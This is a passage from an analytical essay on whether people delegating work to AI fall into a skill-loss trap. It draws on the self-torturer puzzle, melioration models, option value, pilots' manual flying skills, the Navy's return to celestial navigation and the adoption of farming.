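People also tend to favor the way things are simply because they are that way. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about objections to raising human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we can ask her whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks this would be bad too, she should explain why the present amount is about the best one. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

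Suppose someone delegates 60 percent of her writing and thinks that both 50 and 70 percent would be worse. She could explain why if she had tried several levels and settled on 60, but if she drifted there, stopping at the best level would be a coincidence. The test is just as hard for people who object to AI. Someone who opposes any further delegation, but wouldn't want to give up calculators or grocers, should explain why the right amount is however much people delegated when chatbots arrived.

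Bostrom and Ord have a second version of the test for people who do have an explanation. Suppose an illness is about to damage the analyst's writing, and she takes a course to make up for it. The illness then passes, leaving her a better writer than before. She surely wouldn't want to unlearn what the course taught her, so more skill would be good for her to have. But because she has already taken the course, this shows only that a skill is worth having when it takes no further effort. The family wouldn't choose to forget how to grow beans either, but the practice needed to keep that skill may well not be worth it for them.

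### Acceptable steps with an unacceptable sum

Acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total, so the analyst's habit can't be defended by looking only at the steps. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994, first published in 1990) gives the best-known example. A man agrees to wear a device that sends an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may briefly try the other settings, so he knows what is coming. He may then turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but otherwise he may never turn it back. It seems that he should always take the money. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has ten million dollars and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back.

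Quinn thought most people are like this man in one way or another. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes some of his parallels: bites of food and a person's figure, puffs of smoke and lung cancer, pleasant moments of idleness and wasted lives.

One reply is that some of the steps can't have been acceptable. If the final pain outweighs the ten million dollars, then at least one turn of the dial must have done more than $10,000 worth of harm, whether or not he could feel it. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy support this reply with a variation in which a wearer tries each setting many times and describes how it feels. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next one only 96 percent. That gives her evidence that the next setting hurts a little more, even though she can't feel the difference when she compares the two.

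This reply works for the analyst. Once she has delegated more than a quarter of her reports, each further one she delegates harms her more later than it helps her now, so she could find the bad steps if she kept track of all the benefits and harms. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that the reply fails in some cases. If every cigarette carries the same tiny, independent risk of cancer and gives the same pleasure, a smoker faces exactly the same choice each time. According to the standard theory of rational choice, if her preferences stay the same, she should smoke either every cigarette or none. But someone who smokes a few and then quits seems perfectly reasonable.

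Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from projects with no sharp point of completion, such as writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon will not stop you from finishing the book, but you will never finish if you always read one more. You have to work on it often enough, but not at any particular moment. They conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if none of the actions in it is. The self-torturer has to stop before the pain becomes unbearable, but he does not have to stop at any particular setting. They point out that he would never choose the last setting if he could pick one from the whole dial, once and for all, which is the kind of choice Kahn's vote gives to a group.

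They also describe a self-torturer with amnesia. At every step he has forgotten the earlier ones, thinks his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends up in the same agony, but he seems to have acted reasonably throughout. So whether someone knows that their choices form a series affects how we judge them. Someone who drifts is between the self-torturer who knows this and the one with amnesia. She remembers her earlier steps and could easily predict the later ones, but she doesn't think of them as a series.

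Philosophers still disagree about the solution. Michael Bratman thinks the self-torturer should plan to stop at, say, setting 25 and keep to the plan, since he would regret abandoning it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he could go on to 26 and stop there without any harm. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) finds both answers incomplete. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their case against the standard theory fails, both for most vague projects and for the self-torturer himself. He worries that such examples may be just versions of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Duncan Macintosh denies that the self-torturer has to be irrational if he continues to the last setting.

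But he would still gladly give back the money, and that makes his outcome regrettable whether or not we can find the step where he went wrong. The same is true of a student who wants to become a good writer and have free evenings. She can hand any one essay to a chatbot and still become a good writer, but not if she hands over all of them.

### A working definition

An outcome that nobody chose is regrettable if a better one was available and the person, knowing about both, would prefer the better one by standards that do not merely result from the drift.

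A better outcome was open to her if she could have reached it through choices she had, without losing as much along the way as she gained. It was open even if she did not know about it. If she could have known, she also made an avoidable mistake, as the analyst did. Being informed means knowing what it is like to live with each outcome, which the people voting on cars did not know.

The condition about standards is the hardest to apply. A standard that a person picked up along the way can still count, because she may have learned something. One useful check is whether she would still hold it if she had gone the other way. The analyst wanted accurate reports and short working days before she ever used AI, and she still does. If those are what her returns measure, 4 is worse than 6 for her even if she no longer misses writing. The family got the good meals and free mornings they wanted. A grandmother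 who loved the garden for its own sake might have a real regret that the others don't share.

The definition may not determine whether the man who became boring should regret the change. Becoming a father made him content, and he would probably have kept his horror of dull parents if he had stayed childless. If he held some other standard all along, such as wanting a life full of people he loves, that standard could settle the question. Otherwise, there may be no fact about whether he should regret it.

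## Negative internalities: when delegating lowers the value of later choices

The analyst's average falls from 6 to 4 because every report she delegates makes later ones worth a little less to her, and she never takes this into account. This is a negative internality, but a negative internality doesn't always make delegation a trap. The family also ignored how each year of buying food made them worse gardeners, and they ended up eating better than ever. Why the oversight hurt only the analyst depends on what each of them overlooked.

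### What a meliorating person leaves out

As before, x is the share of recent tasks that a person delegated. Write D for the return on delegating at that share and S for the return on doing it oneself. If she keeps x steady, her average payoff is

A = xD + (1 − x)S

Suppose she moves to a slightly higher share and stays there. Her average then changes at the rate

A′ = (D − S) + xD′ + (1 − x)S′

where D′ and S′ are the rates at which D and S change as x rises. D − S is what she gains today by handing over one more task, and a meliorating person looks at nothing else. The internality is the rest of the formula, xD′ + (1 − x)S′. A fall in D costs her something on every task she delegates, so it has weight x. A fall in S costs her something only on the tasks she still does herself, so it has weight 1 − x.

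The analyst's returns were D = 10 − 6x and S = 6 − 2x, so D − S is 4 − 4x and the internality is −2 − 4x. At her best mix, x = 0.25, she sees a gain of 3 and overlooks a loss of 3. Above that share, the loss she overlooks is larger than the gain she sees.

Herrnstein and colleagues allow for people who are somewhere between a meliorator and a maximizer. They weight the internality by μ, which is 0 for someone who ignores it and 1 for someone who counts all of it. The analyst delegates until (D − S) + μ(−2 − 4x) is zero, which happens at x = (2 − μ)/(2 + 2μ). If she counts half of the internality, she stops at x = 0.5 and averages 6, which is 2 more than if she ignored it but the same as she had before AI.

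### The same loss of skill without a trap

Now suppose she needs no skill to use the AI system well, because anyone could brief it and its mistakes are obvious. Her own writing gets worse as before, so S is still 6 − 2x, but D stays at 10.

| Share delegated (x) | Return on delegating (D) | Return on doing it herself (S) | Gain she sees | Internality | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | −2 | 6 |
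| 0.25 | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 6.625 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 7.5 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 8.625 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Her average is now 6 + 2x + 2x², as it was for the family, and it rises from 6 to 10. She overlooks the internality, which is negative at every share below 1. This does her no harm because the gain she sees is always larger than the loss she overlooks. She would still delegate everything if she counted the whole internality.

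She loses as much skill as she did in the trap. But her rusty writing harms her less as she writes fewer reports, and not at all once she writes none. So the outcome depends on whether the return on delegating itself falls.

D can fall somewhat and still leave full delegation as her best choice. Suppose D falls in a straight line from 10 at x = 0 to 10 − k at x = 1. Her average is then 6 + 2x + (2 − k)x². If k is 3 or less, she does best by delegating every report. If k is between 3 and 4, delegating everything beats delegating nothing, but delegating only some reports is better still. Delegating everything leaves her worse off than having no AI only if k is above 4, and in the trap it was 6.

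When D is constant, keeping half the work as a precaution can be worse than delegating all of it or none of it. Suppose the analyst is an excellent writer whose skill fades quickly, so that S = 9.5 − 5x. She averages 9.5 if she delegates nothing and 10 if she delegates everything, but only 8.5 if she delegates half, because she still writes half the reports and her skill has fallen to 7.

Farming is close to the case with a constant D. People can buy a loaf without knowing how to bake, and most can tell whether they like it by eating it. The baker may even get better, like Smith's nail-makers, because he has more customers. The price depends much more on competition from the shop across the road than on whether this family could go back to baking its own bread.

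### What could make the return on delegating fall

Delegating most obviously lowers the value of later choices by making people worse at briefing and checking. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* attributes experts' success with AI partly to long training, which taught them what to ask, what a good answer looks like and where a confident model is likely to be wrong. This is a reason to expect D to depend on skill, but it doesn't establish how much.

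Caosun and Aral build this dependence into their model. There the return on a delegated task is

α + βs − γx

where s is the worker's current skill. α is what the AI contributes whoever is using it, and β is how much the result depends on the user's judgment. The γ term is there because people hand over the easiest tasks first. Drafting from a template has a high α and a low β, so a senior partner gets barely more out of it than a first-year associate. Client strategy is the other way round. A worker who delegates everything eventually has no skill left in this model, so she gets α − γ however large β is. A tool that rewards expertise therefore makes partial delegation more attractive without making full delegation any better.

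Nobody can observe β directly, but Caosun and Aral suggest a rough signal, which is who uses the tool. If experienced people use it more than beginners do for the same task, the tool probably rewards expertise. They also note that β describes a way of using AI rather than the AI system, so the analyst might have a high β when she reworks drafts and a low one when she forwards them unread.

When skill matters this way, more AI help can lower average output even if it helps every worker at their current skill level. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose AI raises a skilled worker's output from 9 to 10 and an unskilled worker's from 3 to 5. If it also reduces the proportion of skilled workers from 80 to 30 percent, average output falls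 from 7.8 to 6.5. Whether average output falls depends on how much the extra help reduces skill compared with how much it raises output directly.

The terms of delegating could also get worse. If only one company sells the system to the analyst whose D is 10, it can raise the price until delegating is barely better for her than writing the report herself. While her own work brings 6, the company has to leave her with at least 6. Once her skill has faded, it has to leave her with only 4, which is what she got in the trap. As with the cook who traded meals for reports, a skill she never used helped keep the terms good. Competition between sellers would protect her. If the company charges everyone the same price, her own loss of skill hardly affects that price. It rises only when many customers have lost their skill, so the harm is mostly an externality.

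If the system fails on one report in ten and the analyst has to write that one herself, D is 9 + 0.1S, so when S falls from 6 to 4, D falls only from 9.6 to 9.4. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a paradox well known from older kinds of automation. As AI becomes more reliable, people need their own skill less often but also get fewer chances to practice it, so they will be rustier when a failure comes. This is a small problem for ordinary reports, because bad ones become rare and each loses at most a few units of value, but for a pilot, one failure could outweigh all the earlier gains.

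Unreliable AI can also do harm by leading people to put in less effort. Aouad and colleagues show that improving an AI's work when it succeeds, without making it fail less often, can lower average output. People expect more help, so they try less and do badly when the help doesn't come. This happens when the benefit of extra help shrinks quickly as the work gets better, because the small gains from the better AI then don't make up for the output lost to reduced effort.

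*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) adds the possibility that AI itself gets worse when people stop practicing, because language models learned from what people wrote while doing their own work. Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, but only 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models, as search engines and documentation improved, and each programmer later had good reason to ask a model instead. AI systems became much better at programming during the same years, so the loss of this one source hasn't yet made delegating code less worthwhile. Any such harm would also be an externality, because one programmer's missing questions make no noticeable difference to a model, and she couldn't avoid the harm by changing her own habits.

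### A model in which reliance follows results

The model by Huang and Vishnoi shows how such a process could unfold over time. A learner's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. The AI's skill is a, and x is again the share of tasks she delegates. The loss on a piece of work is the square of its distance from perfection, so it is (1 − s)² when she does it herself and (1 − a)² when the AI does. Two equations give the rates at which her skill and her reliance change:

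ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − x)(1 − s) − Δxs]

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the skill equation, the term (1 − x)(1 − s) represents learning from practice, which is larger when she does more of the work herself and when she has more left to learn. The term Δxs represents forgetting, where Δ sets its strength. Forgetting grows with the share she delegates and with the skill she has to lose. The factor s(1 − s) in front keeps her skill between 0 and 1.

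The equation for reliance describes melioration. Reliance, x, rises while s is below a and falls while s is above a, and κ sets how quickly she reacts.

Almost every learner ends up with either full skill and no delegation (s = 1, x = 0) or no skill and total delegation (s = 0, x = 1). Both states are stable, because a learner close to either one moves toward it.

Between them is a point where she would stay put if nothing disturbed her. Her skill there equals the AI's, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates, and she practices just enough to make up for what she forgets. This happens at

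s = a, x = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa)

With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, this point is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation share of one third. If she delegates slightly more than that, she forgets faster than she learns, falls behind the AI and delegates even more. If she delegates slightly less, the reverse happens. Mathematicians call this kind of point a saddle. A boundary runs through it, separating learners who end up at full skill from those who end up with none. The boundary rises with skill, so a more skilled learner can delegate more and still reach full skill.

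Huang and Vishnoi prove that a more capable AI lowers this boundary at every level of skill. For example, suppose a learner with a skill of 0.5 delegates 20 percent of her tasks, with Δ still at 2. If the AI's skill is also 0.5, she is below the boundary, overtakes the AI and eventually does everything herself. If the AI's skill is 0.9, the boundary at her skill level is at most about 5 percent, so she is well above it and eventually loses all her skill. She would start taking tasks back only after overtaking the AI, which is much harder when the AI is better.

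In this version of the model, D is constant, so the AI's work doesn't get worse as the learner loses skill. Delegating still causes a lasting loss because she hasn't yet reached her best. The analyst's 6 was already what she could do with full practice, but a beginner compares the AI with what she can do today. A constant D is harmless only if it is at least as high as the return the learner would eventually get from practice. This makes the internality more worrying for students than for people who have already mastered the task.

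With enough practice, the learner reaches a skill of 1 and a loss of zero. If she delegates everything, she keeps the AI's loss, so her lasting loss is (1 − a)², which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and 0.01 when a is 0.9. Better AI makes her more likely to lose her skill, but it also makes losing that skill less harmful to her work. If learners start with a range of skills and habits, very weak AI traps almost none of them, and nearly perfect AI leaves those it traps with almost no lasting loss. The total lasting loss in the model is therefore greatest for AI of intermediate quality.

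Even 0.01 is too pessimistic for someone whose skill would level off short of perfection. If it levels off at 0.8, her loss working alone is 0.04. With an AI at 0.9, she ends up with no skill but slightly better work.

She may also not see the loss for a long time. In the model, an AI user can stay ahead of an otherwise identical learner without AI only until that learner becomes as skilled as the AI. Starting from a skill of 0.4, that learner takes about fifteen times as long to reach 0.9 as to reach 0.5, and many people would have changed jobs by then.

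Huang and Vishnoi consider making delegation less appealing, for example by adding friction. A penalty of 0.24 per delegated task would make an AI at 0.9 only as tempting as one at 0.5, and the learner who delegated a fifth of her tasks would then reach full skill. But the penalty would prevent a lasting loss of only 0.01, and she would go without much of the AI's help while learning.

The conclusion changes when the AI's work depends on the user. In another version of the model, the loss on delegated work is

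(1 − ws − (1 − w)a)²

where w is the weight of the user's own skill. At w = 0 the AI works equally well for anyone. When she has lost all her skill, s is 0 and the lasting loss is (1 − (1 − w)a)²:

| AI's skill (a) | Loss if w = 0 | Loss if w = 0.2 | Loss if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

An AI with a skill of 0.9 leaves her with a loss thirty times as large at w = 0.5 as at w = 0. Even a perfect AI leaves a loss of w², because she can no longer tell it what she needs or make good use of the result.

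Someone with a skill of 0.8 starts using an AI with a skill of 0.9 and ends up delegating everything. If w is 0, her work improves from 0.8 to 0.9 and stays there. If w is 0.5, her first delegated task comes out at 0.85, which is better than she would do alone, so she continues. Once her skill is gone, her work falls to 0.45, but she still delegates because she would do even worse alone. She is in the same trap as the analyst, even though she was already good at the task.

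Studying the AI's work might reduce the loss of skill. Huang and Vishnoi also model people who learn something from what they delegate. If this learning is half as strong as forgetting, a person who delegates everything ends up with a third of the AI's skill instead of none. The model still has a low-skill end state, though it is less bad.

### People may foresee the loss and accept it

An economist could accept this arithmetic and still doubt that anyone is making a mistake. Becker and Murphy (1988) argued in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan that takes the future into account. In their theory, the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the value of the harm to the smoker's later health and earnings. If she smokes it anyway, it was worth the full price to her. Jogging works the same way, except that its later benefits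 lower the full price.

On this view the analyst may know that her skill is fading and think the free afternoons are worth it, in which case there is no internality. Her age also matters, because Becker and Murphy note that someone with n years left, and no other reason to prefer the present, behaves roughly as if she discounted the future at a rate of 1/n a year. That is 5 percent for someone with twenty years left and 50 percent for someone with two. They admit that their definition also covers people who ignore the future completely, and ask whether anyone should call such people rational. If we can explain every habit by assuming enough impatience, calling it rational tells us very little, so the reply needs evidence that people look ahead.

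Becker and Murphy's best evidence is that smokers responded to news about their health. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent eleven years after the 1964 US Surgeon General's report. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, though the worst harm to them was decades away. This is good evidence that many people care about their future once they learn of a danger, but it doesn't show that they had allowed for the danger before then. The analyst has had no such report about her skill.

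Experiments give some reason to think that people overlook internalities even when the delay is only a few seconds. Herrnstein and colleagues describe one in which 17 people earned two cents for each press of either of two keys. The wait after key 1 was always two seconds shorter than after key 2, but both waits grew longer as more of the last ten presses went to key 1. Always pressing key 2 would have earned the most, and always pressing key 1 would have earned 67 percent as much. Nobody found the best strategy, and more than 40 percent of the participants pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten. In later experiments, explaining how to earn the most helped only partly.

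But these people had to discover the rules by trial and error. In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) calculated what an ideal learner would believe after the same experience as players of a similar game. They found that such a learner could reasonably conclude that melioration also gave the best long-run results. So someone can meliorate without being impulsive or reasoning badly. However, the researchers took that experience as given and didn't examine whether the players should have explored more. The analyst never tried working without AI for a month, which could have taught her a lot.

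Becker and Murphy propose a sharper test, based on how people respond to a future price rise. Someone who looks ahead will use less of an addictive good today if she expects its price to rise later, while a myopic person will wait until it does. If an AI company announced that its price would triple in a year, users who started practicing at once would be taking their future skill into account. Users who carried on as before until the price rose probably wouldn't be, at least where the skill takes months to rebuild. Some studies of drug use have found the response Becker and Murphy predicted, but other economists still dispute their theory. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, start from the premise that mechanisms such as attention affect what people do independently of their preferences. If that is right, a person could plan sensibly for her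 future skill and still click the AI button the next day because it is in front of her.

Another useful question is whether people want protection from their own habits. Jon Elster objected that many addicts are ambivalent and wish they had more self-control. Researchers could test this for AI by blocking some volunteers' access for several months and then offering to keep the block in place for a small fee. A person who already plans well has no reason to pay for fewer options, so the reply would be seriously weakened if many volunteers paid.

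The reply also assumes that the person who loses the skill decides how much to delegate. At work, the manager often decides. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a worker planning for ten years would use AI for 14 percent of her work, while a manager who expects to leave in three would have her use it for 26 percent. Under the manager's policy, she ends up with 14 percent less skill than she would have chosen. The manager may foresee this loss, but he expects to leave before it affects him.

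Even if people turned out to be short-sighted, we would still need to know whether the return on delegating falls. Caosun and Aral propose varying how much workers use AI and testing their unaided work every six months. This would measure S, which fell just as much in the harmless case as in the trap. To measure D, researchers could have one group delegate for a year while another keeps practicing, then compare what the two groups produce with AI. Both groups would have to use the same version of the AI system at the start and end. Otherwise a better model could raise everyone's results and hide that the delegators were getting less out of it than they could have.

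## Irreversibility: what it costs to be unable to take a task back

The analyst could get out of her trap by writing every report herself for long enough. The family that replaced its vegetables with a lawn would find it much harder to feed itself again, but is no worse off for that. So whether someone can take a task back doesn't determine whether delegating it is a trap. But being unable to take it back is a disadvantage whenever the delegate might let her down, and economists have a way to work out how large that disadvantage is.

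### What it is worth to keep a skill

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions such as whether to build on wild land that can't be restored afterwards. Anyone who waits can still build later, and may learn in the meantime how much the wild land is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this chance to learn is an extra reason to wait, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The French economist Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

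Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists often call this version quasi-option value, to distinguish it from a related idea about risk aversion. According to the OECD, it requires uncertainty, a step that can't be undone, and an opportunity to learn more before taking that step.

Suppose a delegate brings someone 10 units of value in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of failing in the second. If it fails, she gets nothing unless she can still do the work herself, which would bring her 6 units. To stay able to do it, she has to give up 1 unit in the first period to practice.

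| | First period | Second period if the delegate works | Second period if it fails | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lets the skill go | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| She keeps it up | 9 | 10 | 6 | 18.2 |

Keeping the skill is slightly better because it lets her wait and see before she decides who will do the work in the second period. If she had to decide now, she would choose the delegate, which brings 8 on average against her own 6, and would have no use for her skill. If she waits, she can expect 9.2 instead of 8, so the option is worth 1.2, and she gives up 1 to keep it.

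In general, practice is worthwhile if pL is greater than c, where p is the chance that the delegate fails, L is what the skill would save her if it did, and c is what she gives up to practice. Here the break-even chance is one in six. If L were 6,000 instead of 6, she should practice even if the chance of failure were one in 5,000. For the analyst, L is only 2, because her rusty unaided work still brings 4 instead of 6. With the same c, keeping up her writing would be worthwhile as insurance only if the AI were more likely to fail than to work.

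Being unable to relearn a task makes L larger. If the delegate fails for good with ten periods to go, someone who can relearn the work in one period loses 6, so the break-even chance of failure is still one in six. Someone who can never relearn it loses 60, so practicing is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above one in sixty. Below that, practicing isn't worthwhile even though the loss would be permanent. The family falls below that threshold because their p is the chance that all the shops fail together, and one baker retiring hardly affects it.

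Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone built on the land. Delegation to AI often doesn't fit that assumption, because nobody finds out how well an AI system handles her reports by refusing to use it. In such cases, wanting to keep options open is a reason to run a trial small enough to undo rather than abstain.

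### What can prevent a return

At least four obstacles can stop people from taking a task back:

- They can't relearn it in time. The need may last minutes while the skill takes months.
- The teachers and training posts have gone, so even someone with plenty of time has nowhere to learn.
- People have rebuilt their surroundings around the delegate. A person who gives up her car still knows how to walk, but the shop is now ten miles away.
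- Nobody wants to go back.

Losing the wish to take a task back is no loss if people still wouldn't want it with their old skill restored. It is worrying only when they stopped wanting the task because they could no longer do it, like Elster's fox, who lost interest in grapes he couldn't reach. An institution can prevent the loss of teachers fairly cheaply, but practicing the skill doesn't help someone whose surroundings have changed.

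How often people run out of time to take a task back depends on how fast their skills fade and return. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled many studies of skill decay. After more than a year without practice, the average person did worse than about 92 percent of people had done at the end of training. Physical skills held up better than mental ones. A 1971 experiment found the same difference in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and picturing where the aircraft was.

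Relearning is usually quicker than learning. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the 1880s, needed about a fifth less time to relearn a list of nonsense syllables after a month. That saving is modest, but the syllables were meaningless and he had barely learned them. People keep more of what they studied for years. In 1984 Harry Bahrick reported on over 700 people who had learned Spanish at school or college, some of them fifty years earlier. They forgot a lot in the first few years and then very little for the next quarter of a century. These studies suggest that a person who once knew something well seldom has to start from nothing, though they are mostly about memory and so are weaker evidence about complicated judgment.

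### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

An airline pilot has no time to relearn manual flying when the autopilot disconnects. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up and stalled the aircraft. It hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. In *On the Noble Uses of AI*, which otherwise defends handing a good deal of thinking to machines, the philosopher Kevin Vallier blames skills lost through disuse. But French investigators found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude, so they may never have had some of those skills.

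Better evidence comes from *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). The researchers put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator and took away various kinds of automation. The pilots were a little rusty at scanning instruments and handling the controls, but those skills were mostly intact. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, which all of them had learned to do and none still practiced. Only one pilot completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigation error. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

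Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation, so they couldn't measure how much anyone's skills had declined. But the same gap between manual and mental skills had appeared in 1971. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors. Following what the computer is doing may help pilots keep their skill, but the inattentive pilots may also have been worse navigators all along.

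Aviation regulators now ask for practice in manual flying but don't quite require it. The US regulator's guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), makes each pilot responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand, and advises airlines to identify suitable chances to do so on ordinary flights. A bulletin from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, seeks a balance between using automation and maintaining manual skills. Neither document has the force of law. Pilots may also have reasons not to practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, an article in the aviation trade press, cites restrictive airline policies and pilots' fear that flight-monitoring software will flag them.

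Hand-flying for a few minutes is a small burden, and a failure can kill everyone on board, so pL is greater than c even though failures are rare. The same comparison doesn't justify giving up the autopilot, since flying has become far safer with automation.

### Learning to use a sextant again

The US Naval Academy taught midshipmen to navigate by the stars for more than a century. The academy cut the course in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). A skilled navigator with a sextant can find a ship's position to within about a mile and a half, while GPS can find it to within feet. The course also took up hours that officers needed to learn the new electronic system. Rear Admiral Michael White, the head of Navy training, told Michigan Public (2016), "We don't have infinite training time available."

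Outside the Navy, a retired captain named Terry Carraway set up a foundation to keep celestial navigation alive. It had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, he said, the old navigators had all died.

The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in celestial navigation in 2011, and the Naval Academy followed in 2015. The Academy was worried about cyberattacks, although in its announcement, *Charting a New Course*, Arneson (2015) considers electrical faults and failing satellites more likely causes of trouble. The Academy still had its sextants, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the subject, shared its materials. If every school had made the same sensible decision to drop it in the same decade, the Navy would have had to relearn the skill mostly from books.

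At first the Academy restored very little. The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator found that midshipmen got three hours of theory and did not learn to use a sextant, while officers at the Navy's school in Newport got 26 hours, including sextant practice. One person quoted in HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* thought learning to use a sextant in the field could fill a year of classes. The Navy has since expanded its training. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* describes a course for ships' navigators that grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven in 2026, and an order requiring ships to practice celestial navigation when they cross the open ocean.

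### Too many farmers to go back

The objection that delegation is only division of labor relies heavily on the example of food. But people adopted farming in small steps and later couldn't reverse it, and it may have made many of them worse off for a very long time.

An office that uses AI to take on five times as many clients could get stuck relying on it. Its staff may write as well as ever, but they can't write five times as many reports on their own. Early farmers got stuck in the same way. By sowing a few more seeds or clearing another patch, they got more food from the same land, and they settled down, had children closer together and grew in number. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987), Jared Diamond put hunter-gatherers at rarely more than one person per ten square miles, and farmers at about a hundred times that density. At that ratio, a valley that once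 fed 50 hunter-gatherers would have 5,000 farmers. Any one of them could go back to hunting, but if they all did, there would be food for only 50, however well the rest remembered how to hunt.

Many skeletons suggest that early farmers were less healthy than the people before them. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people who took up maize had about 50 percent more defects in their tooth enamel, a sign of hunger or illness in childhood, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Researchers estimated that life expectancy at birth fell from 26 years to 19. Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected similar studies from around the world in *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), and most also found that early farmers were less healthy.

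James Wood and colleagues challenged this reading in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). Lesions take time to form, so they appear on the bones of a child who survives an infection for years but not on those of one who dies of it quickly. More lesions could therefore mean that more people survived illness. A growing population also has a larger share of children, so more of its dead are young even if nobody's risk of dying has changed. The fall from 26 to 19 may partly reflect a rise in births.

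These doubts apply less to height. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues compared the skeletons of 167 ancient Europeans with their DNA. Relative to earlier hunter-gatherers, the first farmers were about four centimeters shorter than their genes predicted. This is decent evidence that farmers' children in Europe ate worse or were ill more often, but it doesn't settle the question for other continents.

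Most later farmers had no better outcome available, since they couldn't all go back and few of them would have been born without farming. By the working definition, their lives, even if hard, were not a regrettable outcome for them. The early farmers had more choice while there were still few of them. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in much of Britain largely gave up cereals for hazelnuts and livestock some five thousand years ago, when the population was falling. If they are right, population size was the main obstacle to going back. We can't infer much from the family's good bread today about whether each earlier generation gained from farming.

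### A model in which lost skill barely returns

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that dependence on AI could become practically irreversible for whole societies. Their model resembles the one by Huang and Vishnoi, in which people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. In the symbols used earlier, s is a person's skill, x the share of tasks she delegates and a the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1:

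ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − x) − βsx

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[γ(a − s) + δx̄]

α sets how fast skill grows with practice, and β sets how fast it fades with delegation. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets someone with no skill learn a little. In the second equation, γ sets how strongly people respond to the AI's advantage. The last term is social pressure, which grows with x̄, the average share that people delegate.

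Park and colleagues simulated 100 people who start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. With an AI below 0.80, their average skill stays above 0.80, but it falls to 0.594 with an AI at 0.85, 0.162 with one at 0.90, and 0.045 with one at 0.95. The fall is steepest near 0.85, which the paper calls a critical threshold. The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize predator and prey populations.

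Changing the speeds of learning and forgetting moves the threshold only slightly, but the threshold probably depends a lot on the starting skill of 0.8. In the equations without random variation, people who start out skilled enough and delegate little can keep their full skill alongside any AI below 1.

The paper also tests a rule that people must do a fifth of their tasks without AI. With an AI at 0.90, this raises final skill from 0.159 to 0.305, a 92 percent increase. That is still well below the 0.5 that the paper treats as resilient, and the rule would have to cover 40 percent of tasks to exceed that threshold. The paper estimates that the rule lowers productivity by about 20 percent on practice days. But in the paper's model, people would work at 0.305 on those days while the AI could work at 0.90, a loss of about two thirds.

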